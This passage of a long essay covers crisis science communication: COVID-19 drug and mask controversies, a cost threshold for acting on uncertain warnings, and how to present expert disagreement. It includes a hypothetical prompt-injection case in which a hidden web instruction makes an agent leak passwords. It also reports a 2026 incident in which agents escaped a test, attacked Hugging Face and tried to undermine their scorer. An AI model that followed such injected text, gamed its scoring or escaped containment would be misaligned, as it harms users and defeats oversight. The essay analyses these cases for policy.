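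In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a student in London, noticed copied passages in the preprint. Lawrence and several data analysts then found repeated blocks of patient records and patients who had apparently died before the trial began. The preprint server withdrew the paper. Bryant's team left it out of their analysis and still found a 49% reduction. Hill's team reassessed every trial and found that the benefit disappeared when they excluded those that looked fraudulent or had a high risk of bias. In 2022 a trial of 1,358 patients in Brazil found that 14.7% of those on ivermectin needed hospital care, against 16.3% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

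Governments reacted differently to the early evidence on ivermectin. Peru added the drug to its national treatment guidelines in May 2020, after a white paper that relied on a preprint using Surgisphere's data. The FDA never authorised it for COVID-19. A US treatment panel that had advised against it moved to a neutral position in January 2021, after hearing from researchers who were pooling the trials. Many Americans didn't wait for official approval. In one week of August 2021, a month after a different ivermectin preprint was withdrawn, pharmacies filled about 88,000 prescriptions for the drug, compared with roughly 3,600 a week before the pandemic.

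### Acting too late

In February 2020, the US Surgeon General told people to stop buying masks. He said that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching" the virus, and that health workers would be in danger if they ran out. Readers could reasonably ask why health workers needed masks if masks didn't work.

Officials had reasons for the advice. Earlier trials of masks against influenza in the community had found little effect, and most experts still thought that people without symptoms rarely passed the virus on. The shortage was also real. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) found that health workers sometimes had to work in inadequate protective equipment. Patient Safety Learning's *Presentation by David Osborn to the Safer Healthcare Biosafety Network* (2025) describes a message in which Matt Hancock, then health secretary, feared a "loo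 roll type rush" if the media advised people to wear masks. Osborn, who campaigns for better protection of health workers, presents this as evidence against the government.

On 3 April 2020 the CDC reversed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings. People could make these at home, so recommending them did not reduce hospitals' mask supplies, and officials could have done so in February. In June Anthony Fauci said that concern about supplies had influenced the earlier advice. England recommended face coverings in enclosed spaces on 11 May, and the WHO changed its position in June.

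The delay in recommending masks may have caused fewer deaths than its critics suppose. The largest mask trial, which covered about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% in the villages that received masks and encouragement. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%, a real but modest effect. The greater damage was probably to officials' credibility, because they had presented a worry about supply as a finding about effectiveness. People who learned the real reason had grounds to doubt officials' other statements.

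The WHO took much longer on airborne spread. On 28 March 2020 it declared on Twitter, under the word "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. At the time it said the virus spread through droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or so, and on hands and surfaces. Health agencies generally classed particles wider than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets. Aerosol physicists put the boundary nearer 100 micrometres, which means much of what people breathe out stays in the air. Beggs (2024), an expert witness to the British inquiry, lists this division into droplets and aerosols among the misconceptions behind the dispute.

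Barry Jones, who chairs CATA, an alliance of health organisations that campaigned on airborne spread, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group of government advisers had warned of likely aerosol spread on 14 April 2020 and that officials ignored the warning. By July, British advisers were recommending that hairdressers wear face coverings because plastic visors were unlikely to stop fine aerosols, according to a paper in the Inquiry's evidence (2024). That month, 239 scientists signed an open letter urging health bodies to recognise airborne spread.

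The WHO changed its wording in small steps. It first conceded that airborne spread was possible. In December 2020 it said that aerosols could spread the virus in particular settings, such as crowded and badly ventilated rooms. A review in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) shows that the WHO's hospital guidance still said in July 2021 that the virus spread mainly between people in close contact. The WHO did not call the virus airborne without such qualifications until the end of 2021. In late 2022 its departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, expressed regret that it had not done so much earlier.

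Hospital staff took "airborne" to mean a disease like measles, which called for isolation rooms and tight-fitting respirators for everyone on the ward. Few countries could have supplied those in 2020, and early household studies suggested that the virus was much less contagious than measles. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, told the inquiry that with today's knowledge there might have been more emphasis on ventilation. Osborn rejects the idea that this required hindsight, citing an April 2020 statement from the British workplace safety regulator about the risk from aerosols.

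Advice about fresh air was easier to give than advice about respirators, but it also came late. Britain ran the slogan "Hands, Face, Space" from September 2020 and added "Fresh Air" only in March 2021, after its second and deadliest winter wave. The main drawback of opening a window is losing a little heat. Officials seem to have required the same proof of airborne spread for every precaution, when the easy ones deserved a much lower standard than the burdensome ones.

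### What the official reviews found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* sums up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". It says that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier and that, according to modelling, England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July. It rejects the claim that the lockdown itself was wrong, but says that earlier, milder restrictions might have shortened it or made it unnecessary.

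The figure of 23,000 is uncertain. In the full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) warns that epidemic models usually assume people change their behaviour only when the rules change. Behaviour actually shifted a lot, often unpredictably, so nobody can say exactly what an earlier order would have added. The direction of the effect is much less doubtful than its size. The BBC reported that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, admitted scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the size of the wave precisely with measures short of a lockdown.

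The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* recommends that future infection control guidance treat every plausible route of transmission as possible until enough evidence rules it out. The WHO applied the opposite burden of proof in 2020.

The United States has had no comparable national inquiry. Two House subcommittees investigated instead, and each mostly blamed the other side. In 2022, a Democratic-led subcommittee reported that White House officials had pressed the FDA to restore the hydroxychloroquine authorisation after it was revoked. In 2024, a Republican-led subcommittee criticised health officials for reversing their advice on masks without showing the public the data. Both complaints have some merit, but a reader needs both reports to find them.

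### A threshold for acting

The mistakes on both sides can be set against each other with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is true. Let *F* be the cost of acting on it if it turns out to be false, and *L* the extra harm from not acting in time if it turns out to be true. On average, acting now costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and not acting costs *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

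*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If acting on a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a true warning does 9, the threshold for acting is a 10% chance that the warning is true. Of ten warnings that each have a 10% chance of being true, an official can expect nine to be false and one to be true. Acting on all ten would then do 9 units of harm, the same as ignoring them all. Above 10%, acting does less harm on average, even when most of the warnings are false, so an official who follows this rule will often look foolish afterwards.

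In April 2020 President Trump defended hydroxychloroquine by asking what people had to lose. This is the same rule stated informally, with *F* close to zero and *L* a death. But *F* was higher than that, because the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm and lupus patients needed the supply. The calculation also left out a third choice, giving the drug in a trial to learn whether it worked.

The rule compares only acting now with not acting at all, so that third choice matters a lot. Suppose a reliable check takes two days, and that delay causes harm of 0.5 if the finding is true. The table gives the average harm from each choice when *F* is 1 and *L* is 9.

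| Probability that the finding is true | Act now | Don't act | Check for two days, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 8.10 | 0.45 |

Under the simple rule, 20% is high enough to act, but checking first costs only an eighth as much. Checking stops being worthwhile at 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%, which comes from the same formula with the cost of two days' delay in place of *L*. Even if the check gave the wrong answer one time in ten, checking first at 20% would cost about 0.35, less than half the cost of acting at once. But in an epidemic that doubles every three days, the cost of delay rises so quickly that a check taking weeks is seldom worth the wait.

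Officials can also act on weaker evidence when the action is easy to reverse, because a false alarm then does harm only until they reverse it. Suppose a restriction would do 1 unit of harm over ten weeks, and the official can lift it after one week. *F* falls to 0.1 and the threshold to about 1%. The WHO's pause was easy to reverse in this way. The FDA could not easily recall 2.4 million courses of a drug, and it allowed patients who had already started treatment to finish. Confident public statements are also hard to take back, which is a reason to be slower to say "masks don't work" than to say "please leave the masks for nurses".

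The rule also leaves out how a false alarm affects people's response to later warnings. Suppose a false alarm makes people 5% less responsive to each of the next two real warnings, each worth 9. That adds 0.9 to *F* and raises the threshold from 10% to about 17%. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the effect, although Kreps and Kriner found that trust in science could fall when projections were reversed. Officials also lose credibility when they warn too late, so the risk of a false alarm can't justify silence by itself.

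The hardest objection concerns disasters. If a missed warning would do 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting drops to 0.1%. Officials following the rule would then act on nearly every rumour that is frightening enough, and whoever described the worst catastrophe would control the policy. There would be as many as 999 false alarms for every real danger, and the public would stop listening long before the real one arrived. The rule is still useful for judging the value of quick checks and small, reversible precautions when the stakes are extreme. But it is a poor guide to drastic action on a 0.1% chance, because nobody can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

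### What scientists advise and what ministers decide

The rule also helps to separate scientific questions from political ones. Scientists should judge how likely a finding is to be true, and they and economists can estimate parts of *F* and *L*, such as deaths or lost income. But expertise can't settle how many weeks of closed schools are justified to avoid a given number of deaths. Someone voters can remove from office should make that judgement.

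British ministers blurred the line between scientific advice and political decisions in 2020. They used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Hallett concludes that the phrase hid their responsibility for decisions that also depended on economics and politics, and may have contributed to the abuse that scientists received. Vallance preferred to say that "science advisers advise and ministers decide." A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) in defence of the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, also calls "following the science" unhelpful.

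Some ministers defended the phrase "following the science". Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, told the inquiry that politicians had considered the scientists' advice and then made the decisions themselves. Arlene Foster, the first minister, called the phrase "something of a comfort blanket for society in general". That comfort may have been useful in the first weeks of a lockdown. But the phrase became a problem once the advice changed, because people who had heard that science dictated the policy could only conclude that the science had been wrong.

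Political considerations also influenced the scientific advice. John Edmunds, one of the government's modellers, said that in early March his group had been slow to model a lockdown because it wasn't clear that radical measures were politically acceptable. As a result, ministers didn't get a proper estimate of the option they eventually chose. The mask advice had a similar fault, since officials let concern about supply, which belongs in *F*, affect what they said about effectiveness, which belongs in *p*.

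Britain had a large structure for scientific advice but no equivalent for economics. The Treasury had no estimate of how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. In September 2020 its paper for the chancellor on a proposed short lockdown described the economic effect as "catastrophic" but did not analyse the economic effect of letting infections rise. The Treasury said too much was unknown, above all how people would behave, for any such model to be reliable, though epidemic modellers had the same problem and published ranges. By October Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was writing: "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

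Ministers also have to understand their advisers. Vallance's diary for July 2020 records that Johnson struggled with the idea of doubling times, and Hallett says that other ministers had trouble with scientific concepts too. This is a serious weakness when the harm from delay is growing exponentially.

Hallett recommends that advisers state how confident they are, which SAGE did only occasionally, and set out a menu of options without choosing between them. She also recommends that governments publish both the scientific and the economic advice as soon as possible. In 2020 the public could not read SAGE's minutes until 29 May, more than two months into the lockdown.

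### One unconfirmed report on a regulator's desk

No AI regulator has tested any of this in a crisis, so what follows is inference, and all the figures are invented. In a hypothetical case, a security researcher tells a regulator that a hidden instruction on a web page can make a popular AI agent send out its users' saved passwords. Nobody else has been able to reproduce the problem, and the developer says it can't either.

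Of the last 50 reports of this kind, 5 turned out to be true, so the regulator's technical staff start with a probability of 10%. This researcher supplied a complete log of the agent's actions. In the past, 90% of true reports came with a complete log, and so did 40% of false ones. The log therefore multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4, which is a probability of 20%.

The regulator could order the company to suspend the agent, which would cost its customers £20 million a week. If the report is true and nobody acts, stolen passwords will cost £60 million a week. The developer could instead switch off only the agent's access to saved passwords, which would cost customers £2 million a week and prevent 90% of the harm. Engineers with access to the company's systems would need two days to find out whether the report is true.

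| Response over one week | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Suspend the agent | £20.0 million |
| Do nothing | £12.0 million |
| Check for two days, then switch off password access if the report is true | £4.6 million |
| Switch off password access for the whole week without checking | £3.2 million |
| Switch off password access now, check, and restore it if the report is false | £2.1 million |

Arguments about cases like this tend to be about whether to ban the product or leave it alone, which are the two most expensive responses. The cheapest response stays the best choice at any probability above about 4%, so the staff don't have to agree on an exact figure before the regulator acts. This is useful because the 20% estimate is based on 50 old reports and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

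The cost estimates are a weaker point, because the developer will probably supply the £2 million and £20 million figures, and it gains if the regulator thinks that any interruption is ruinous. The regulator should ask some of the customers as well. The cheapest response is possible only if the company has built the agent with a switch that turns off one function without turning off the rest, so a rule requiring such switches would have to be in place before the crisis.

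The FDA asked hospitals for reports, but most apparently didn't send them and kept the drug anyway. That experience suggests attaching conditions to the order. The regulator could require the developer to report every attempted password theft while the check runs, and make permission to restore the function depend on those reports.

The regulator should publish two short documents, signed by different people. In one, the technical staff say that the report has about a one in five chance of being true, explain why, and list what would change their minds. In the other, the head of the agency says, "I have ordered this feature turned off for two days because I think the protection is worth the inconvenience." If the engineers then clear the product, the agency should lift the order the same day and say that it would give the same order again on the same evidence. At 20%, about four out of five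 such orders will turn out to have been unnecessary, and the agency should tell the public this before it issues the first one.

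## Presenting disagreement among experts

The technical staff in that example agreed on one figure, but real advisers often disagree, and in a crisis the public hears the disagreement along with the advice. In October 2020, two groups of well-qualified scientists published opposing plans for the coming winter, ten days apart, and each invited colleagues around the world to sign its plan.

Experts may disagree about the facts, about how to weigh one harm against another, or about who counts as an expert. Anyone explaining a dispute to the public should say which of these it involves. More evidence can settle a disagreement about facts, but not one about how to weigh harms. Arguments about credentials can distract people from both of those questions.

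### Two plans for the winter of 2020

Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, named after the Massachusetts town where a free-market think tank hosted them. They pointed out that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely as the young to die of COVID-19. They argued that lockdowns were also doing harm by reducing childhood vaccinations and cancer screenings and worsening mental health, and that poorer people suffered most. They expected every population to reach herd immunity eventually, the point at which enough people are immune that infections stop growing, so they wanted to get there with the fewest deaths. Under their proposal, "focused protection", people at low risk would return to normal life. Care homes would test visitors and rely on staff who had already recovered, and older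 people living at home would have groceries delivered.

Eighty researchers responded in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum. They argued that an epidemic among the young would spread beyond them. In some regions up to 30% of people were vulnerable, and many of them lived with or depended on people who would be catching the virus. Nobody knew how long immunity lasted, and if it faded, epidemics would keep recurring. Younger people could also be ill for months, and full hospitals would be unable to properly treat patients with other diseases. The researchers argued that restrictions, with financial support for people who lost income, would bring infections low enough for testing and tracing to control the virus until vaccines arrived.

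Much of this was a dispute about facts, and later evidence bears on most of it.

| Question | Declaration | Memorandum | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a country shield vulnerable people while the virus spreads among everyone else? | Yes, with enough effort | No, there are too many and they depend on others | No country tried it in full. Many thousands of care home residents in England died that winter, although homes were testing their staff regularly. |
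| Does infection give lasting immunity? | Long enough for herd immunity | Nobody knows | It protected most people for many months, but new variants reinfected many from late 2021. |
| Should plans count on a vaccine? | No, waiting for one would do irreparable damage | Yes, within months | The first large trial reported success on 9 November 2020. |
| Do lockdowns do lasting harm? | Yes, and it is severe | Yes, but uncontrolled spread does more | Pupils lost a lot of learning, and many had not caught up years later. |

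The John Snow Memorandum did better on the vaccine, which mattered most for timing, and probably on shielding. The Great Barrington Declaration did better on schools, and its optimistic claims about immunity were partly right.

A rough calculation shows how much the death toll depended on shielding. Take a country of 67 million people, about Britain's size, where a fifth are vulnerable. Suppose infection kills 3% of the vulnerable and 0.05% of everyone else, and the epidemic ends once three-quarters of the less vulnerable have caught the virus. About 20,000 of the less vulnerable die. If shielding limits infection to 5% of the vulnerable, another 20,000 people die. If 40% of the vulnerable catch the virus, the extra deaths number about 160,000. The total therefore ranges from 40,000 to 180,000, depending on the share of vulnerable people infected, which neither document estimated. Britain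 recorded about 85,000 COVID-19 deaths between early October 2020 and early April 2021, with heavy restrictions and a fast vaccination campaign. Someone told only that scientists disagreed about lockdown would not have learned that the central question was how many vulnerable people would be infected despite shielding.

The two groups also weighed harms differently. Even if they had agreed on every figure, they might still have disagreed about how to weigh a year of a child's education against an old person's life, or whether it was fairer to confine only the vulnerable or everyone. In 2023 Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the pandemic, admitted that public health officials tended to put infinite value on saving a life and none on avoiding disruption to other people's lives.

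In October 2020 Collins had treated the dispute as one about credentials. Four days after the declaration was signed, he sent Anthony Fauci an email that called its authors "fringe" epidemiologists and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down". He had some reason to worry, because the authors had just met the US health secretary and their website accepted signatures from anyone, including a "Dr Johnny Bananas". But all three authors held senior posts at leading universities. The memorandum's title included the words "scientific consensus", but John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who was himself critical of lockdowns, later found many highly cited scientists among the leading signatories of both documents. The email became public in December 2021, and supporters of the declaration have since cited it as proof of suppression. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025.

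### When two official bodies disagree

In autumn 2021, Finland's health institute, THL, and the ministry it reports to disagreed over restrictions. THL's job was to assess the epidemic, while the ministry also had to consider hospital capacity, the law and the views of elected politicians. They could therefore reach different conclusions from the same infection figures. Much of the dispute was probably about trade-offs and whose decision it was.

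THL's ratings in the Finnish surveys still rose, and an institute that contradicts its own ministry may look more independent. But the surveys had no question about this dispute, and vaccination and the easing of restrictions could have raised the ratings anyway.

A British case from the same autumn is easier to classify because the advisers explained what they had and hadn't considered. In September 2021 the JCVI, which advises the UK government on vaccines, declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15. It judged the benefit to their health too small, given the uncertain risk of heart inflammation. Within days the government decided to offer the vaccine, partly because it expected vaccination to reduce disruption to schooling, which the committee had left out of its assessment.

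That explanation covers only part of the disagreement, since CDC officials recommended the same vaccine for children on medical grounds. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* (2025), a philosophical paper based partly on this case, suggests that experts looking at the same data may also disagree about how much evidence is enough. A cautious expert gives more weight to rare side effects that early data can't exclude, while an "early adopter" gives more weight to the benefits people lose by waiting. Both positions are reasonable, but neither is based on science alone.

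### How audiences react

*Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust* (Mainous, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2022 survey of 5,842 American adults. Among people who thought that experts' health recommendations often conflict, 61% had high trust in government health agencies as a source of information, compared with 82% of those who thought such conflict rare. The gap for scientists was much smaller, at 83% and 87%, and trust in doctors was not significantly linked to perceived conflict.

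People who said recommendations seemed to change often trusted the agencies less, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for perceived conflict among experts. If that pattern reflects cause and effect, agencies lose more trust when experts contradict each other than when the agencies revise their own advice.

Noticing contradictions may not have lowered trust, because everyone answered only once and people who already distrusted an agency may have been quicker to notice contradictions. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income and trust in social media, but not for political party, a serious omission given how far confidence in scientists fell among Republicans. The trust question was also about cancer information, not COVID-19.

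Experiments can separate cause from effect. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) had people read 16 invented news items of about 50 words each, based on real findings in *Nature* and *Science*. In each item, a scientist reported a finding, such as that northern black swifts fly higher on moonlit nights, and another professor, from either the relevant field or a different one, called it "debatable". The table gives average ratings out of 10.

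| Participants | Trust in the scientist, dissenter from another field | Trust in the scientist, dissenter from the same field | Belief in the finding, dissenter from another field | Belief in the finding, dissenter from the same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 psychology students | 6.54 | 5.83 | 6.19 | 5.54 |
| 110 people online, many nationalities | 6.55 | 6.03 | 6.24 | 5.94 |
| 105 Australians online | 7.05 | 6.55 | 6.83 | 6.37 |

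People sensibly gave more weight to an objection from someone in the right field, but they were much worse at allowing for a dissenter's interests. Half of the dissenters had something to gain, for example because they worked for a maker of weight-loss pills. Only the students took this into account when judging the scientist or the finding. In the third experiment, people rated a dissenter with such an interest as less trustworthy than one without (3.96 against 4.95), but this did not restore their trust in the scientist. A company could therefore weaken an outside finding by having a qualified employee call it debatable, even if every news report names the employer.

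Every item in van Antwerpen and colleagues' experiments contained a dissenter, so the results don't show how much trust people lose simply by learning that experts disagree. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty comes closer to answering this. It found that disagreement among experts mostly had negative effects, whereas error ranges and probabilities mostly had neutral or positive ones. This fits the experiments with unemployment figures and death forecasts, in which giving a range reduced trust only slightly. A range probably reassures readers that someone knows the limits of the evidence, whereas they can see from a disagreement that at least one expert is wrong, but not which one.

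Audiences also have their own ideas about who is an expert. *Outsciencing the scientists* (Heyerdahl, Borzykh and colleagues, 2023) reports a December 2020 survey of 7,000 people in seven European countries, who could explain their answers in their own words. Of the 401 explanations that cited existing research, 201 came from people who distrusted their country's scientists and 200 from people who trusted them. The few individual scientists whom respondents named with approval had all challenged the mainstream. One was Didier Raoult, who led the Marseille study of hydroxychloroquine. Calling someone like Raoult a fake expert is unlikely to work on people who can point to his professorship and publications. It is better to address the evidence, for example by explaining that his team's study left out patients who did badly.

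### What hidden disagreement costs

Open disagreement may lower trust, which gives officials a reason to settle their differences in private and speak with one voice. But they can also lose trust if the disagreement comes out later, as it did with a dengue vaccine in the Philippines. The government began giving the vaccine to schoolchildren in 2016, although some scientists had warned that it might make the disease worse in children who had never been infected. In November 2017 the manufacturer confirmed this. According to surveys by Heidi Larson and colleagues, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines in general are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. The harm and the political scandal that followed must explain much of that drop. But officials would have faced much less blame if they had publicized the warning and tested children for past infection first.

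Experts also hide their doubts. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* describes how experts in the minority in a heated dispute can either speak out and accept the consequences or agree in public while doubting in private. The more of them keep quiet, the weaker an apparent consensus is as evidence. Suppose that 30% of the experts in a field doubt an official claim. If everyone speaks freely, the chance that ten experts picked at random all support the claim is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so a unanimous panel is good evidence that doubt is rare. If four out of five doubters keep quiet, each expert has a 94% chance of appearing to agree, and the panel is unanimous 54% of the time.

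No experiment has compared how much trust officials lose by admitting disagreement with how much they lose when the disagreement comes out later. The closest is Batteux's vaccine study, in which the speaker who had sounded certain lost more trust after bad news than the one who had given a range. My guess is that a concealed dispute would do more damage than an overconfident number, because people can forgive a mistake more easily than concealment.

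### One voice, a recorded minority or an open debate

A single agreed message suits urgent instructions. If every adviser thinks people should change a password tonight, their disagreement about how the attacker got in doesn't matter to the public. This approach fails when officials also use it to describe the evidence. The WHO kept to its position on airborne spread of COVID-19 long after many specialists had rejected it, and an organization that has presented its view as unanimous has to contradict itself to change its position.

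A panel can also publish its majority view together with the minority's reasons. On 10 December 2020, the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, to support emergency use of Pfizer's vaccine. Some who voted against it objected mainly to including 16- and 17-year-olds. Anyone who looked up their reasons learned that the disagreement was not about whether the vaccine worked in adults.

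Recorded votes have problems too. Campaigners can quote the four dissenters and leave out the 17 in the majority, and readers may mistake a 17–4 vote for an 81% chance that the majority is right. The result also depends on who chose the panel. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* warns that majorities can form through career incentives or loyalty to a leader, and proposes taking an objection seriously if a "reasonable minority" of experts holds it. Somebody still has to decide what is reasonable, so the panel should set a rule before it knows who will dissent, such as allowing any two members to publish a signed objection of up to 300 words.

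Open debate exposes errors fastest and protects dissenters best. In May 2020, British scientists unhappy with the secrecy around the government's advisory group, SAGE, set up a rival called Independent SAGE and broadcast its meetings online. Viewers could hear the arguments, but the similar names made it harder to tell which group was advising the government. Open debate usually fails through false balance, in which a broadcaster gives one guest from each side equal time and the audience concludes that the field is evenly split. In experiments on climate news, Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that this format made people doubt the scientific consensus, and that telling them where most of the evidence lay reduced the effect.

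None of these arrangements suits every dispute. When experts disagree about facts, it is most useful to publish the minority's reasons and the test that would show who is right. A disagreement about costs should go to whoever has the authority to decide, with the options set out. When the dispute is over credentials, readers need facts about the people involved. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things an outsider can check: each side's arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. This list would have given little help to parents choosing between the JCVI and the CDC, because the two looked much the same on most of it. It is more useful when the experts differ in relevant experience or in who pays them.

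### How grave was the July 2026 attack?

Public disagreement about AI is already following a similar pattern. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, early news coverage was mostly alarmed. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* calling the attack "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and the Associated Press describing a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of threats to humanity. These judgements appeared before any outsider had studied OpenAI's records.

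Some people who did study them were at least as worried. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, felt the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that models were known for six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

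Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, contrast this reading with the one most common among security specialists, that a company neglected basic precautions. They consider the polarization between the two groups counterproductive and take a position in between. They think control methods that already existed would have prevented the attack, but keeping more capable agents under control will take investment companies haven't yet made.

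The two camps could agree that ordinary precautions might have worked in July and still disagree about next year. Their factual disagreement is over whether agents will learn to hide what they do faster than companies learn to contain them. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured that the agents were bad at covering their tracks and attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm. Cotra is less reassured, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators, and might have hidden much better from people if they had tried. Researchers could test that by giving agents in a sealed environment a reason to hide from human reviewers and measuring how often the reviewers notice.

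Other critics are mainly concerned with responsibility. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than on the managers who set up the test risk building the company's defence for it. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames journalists for repeating the industry's story about powerful agents and denies that the agents were "cheating". The denial goes too far, since the outside investigators concluded that the agents had been trying to undermine the scoring of their test. But there is a real danger in repeating a company's story, and a company can be negligent even if its model is dangerous.

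Part of the argument is about language. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection to a viral essay that described "civilizations" of agents that were excited, desperate or willing to die. Seth argues that such words distract people from the lax test conditions and lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted that way. Communicators can avoid this problem without settling what an agent is. For example, "The agents sent each other messages and attacked a website to learn how the test was scored" is accurate on either view.

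People also disagree about whose opinion should count. In *Going rogue*, Häggström criticises a Swedish robotics professor for suggesting to a newspaper that the affair might have been an OpenAI publicity stunt. Häggström then received messages defending the idea, including one from an academic computer scientist. To most readers, a robotics professor sounds like an expert on AI agents, much as professors from neighbouring fields in van Antwerpen's experiments sounded qualified enough to call a finding debatable. The suspicion was reasonable in the first days because companies gain from alarm, but METR and Redwood Research have since examined the attack on OpenAI's premises. A reporter who quotes the suspicion now should also mention their examination.

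A public body could have summarised the dispute in the autumn like this:

> OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Outside investigators who examined the records agree that this happened. Researchers disagree about what it means for the future. Some expect more capable agents to defeat security controls and hide what they are doing. Others expect controls to keep up if companies invest in them. Tests in the coming year should help show who is right. How far to slow AI development in the meantime also depends on how much risk the public will accept, and elected politicians should decide that. We list below the researchers we consulted, how many held each view, and who pays them.

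Experts can make their disagreements easier to summarize by saying what has changed their minds. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, described AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy measures. In September 2026 they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still hold most of their original position, and readers can see which parts they changed because of the evidence.

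### Expert panels on AI

AI has a standing panel that could present disagreement in an orderly way. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which has more than 100 expert contributors and the backing of about 30 governments. The report summarises evidence without recommending policies, which keeps out most disputes about the costs of policies. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts considered losing control of AI implausible, others considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

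That wording is honest, but readers can't tell from it whether the experts split evenly or 95 to 5. A survey would show this. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the long-term risks. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about one in seven of the researchers contacted replied, and the answers are now three years old, but the result still makes it hard for either side to call the other a fringe. A panel could ask its members three or four standard questions within days of an incident and publish the spread of answers.

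The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, offers a useful format. Since 2010 it has asked its authors to rate the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts separately. The ratings can differ because experts may all agree on the basis of very little evidence. In July, an AI panel using this scheme might have reported "robust evidence, high agreement" that the agents had attacked Hugging Face, and "limited evidence, low agreement" on whether future agents would evade today's controls.

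The Safety Report in its present form is too slow for a crisis. Its second edition came out in February 2026, five months before the attack. Its team published two shorter updates in late 2025, so a faster product is possible. Before issuing an emergency statement, though, members would need to have agreed how many of them must reply, how long dissenters have to write their objections, and whether people employed by the company involved may vote. Van Antwerpen's evidence suggests that disclosing their employer would not stop their objections from swaying readers, so it would be safer to let them answer questions but not vote. None of the audience experiments described here involved AI, but a panel that tried this could test two versions of its statement on a few thousand people before it needed to publish one.

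## Correcting and retracting what has been said

Even when panels word their statements carefully, some of what people publish in a crisis will turn out to be wrong. When a medical journal retracts a paper, an editor publishes a notice, marks the paper as retracted and leaves it online so that readers can see what went wrong. Editors followed some version of this process for several hundred COVID-19 papers during the pandemic, but journals were better at catching errors than at telling readers about them.

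### How many papers, out of how many

By March 2022 the Retraction Watch Database, the most complete public list of retractions, contained 143 journal articles and 40 preprints with COVID-19 or its virus in the title. Preprints made up 22% of these retractions, which is close to their share of the literature. Fraser's team had found that about a quarter of COVID-19 papers in the first ten months of the pandemic were preprints. The lower number of retracted preprints therefore does not show that they were more reliable than journal articles. The comparison is loose, because the two counts cover different periods and because scientists who lose faith in a preprint often abandon it without formally withdrawing it.

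There were many COVID-19 retractions mainly because there were so many COVID-19 papers. *Retraction inaction*, in Monash Lens, reports 212 retractions among more than 270,000 papers, or about 8 in 10,000. Furuse (2024), in *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a rate of 6 in 10,000 among the 24.5 million medical papers indexed between 1999 and 2022. In the pandemic years, the retraction rate for COVID-19 papers was lower than for papers on tuberculosis, hepatitis C or influenza.

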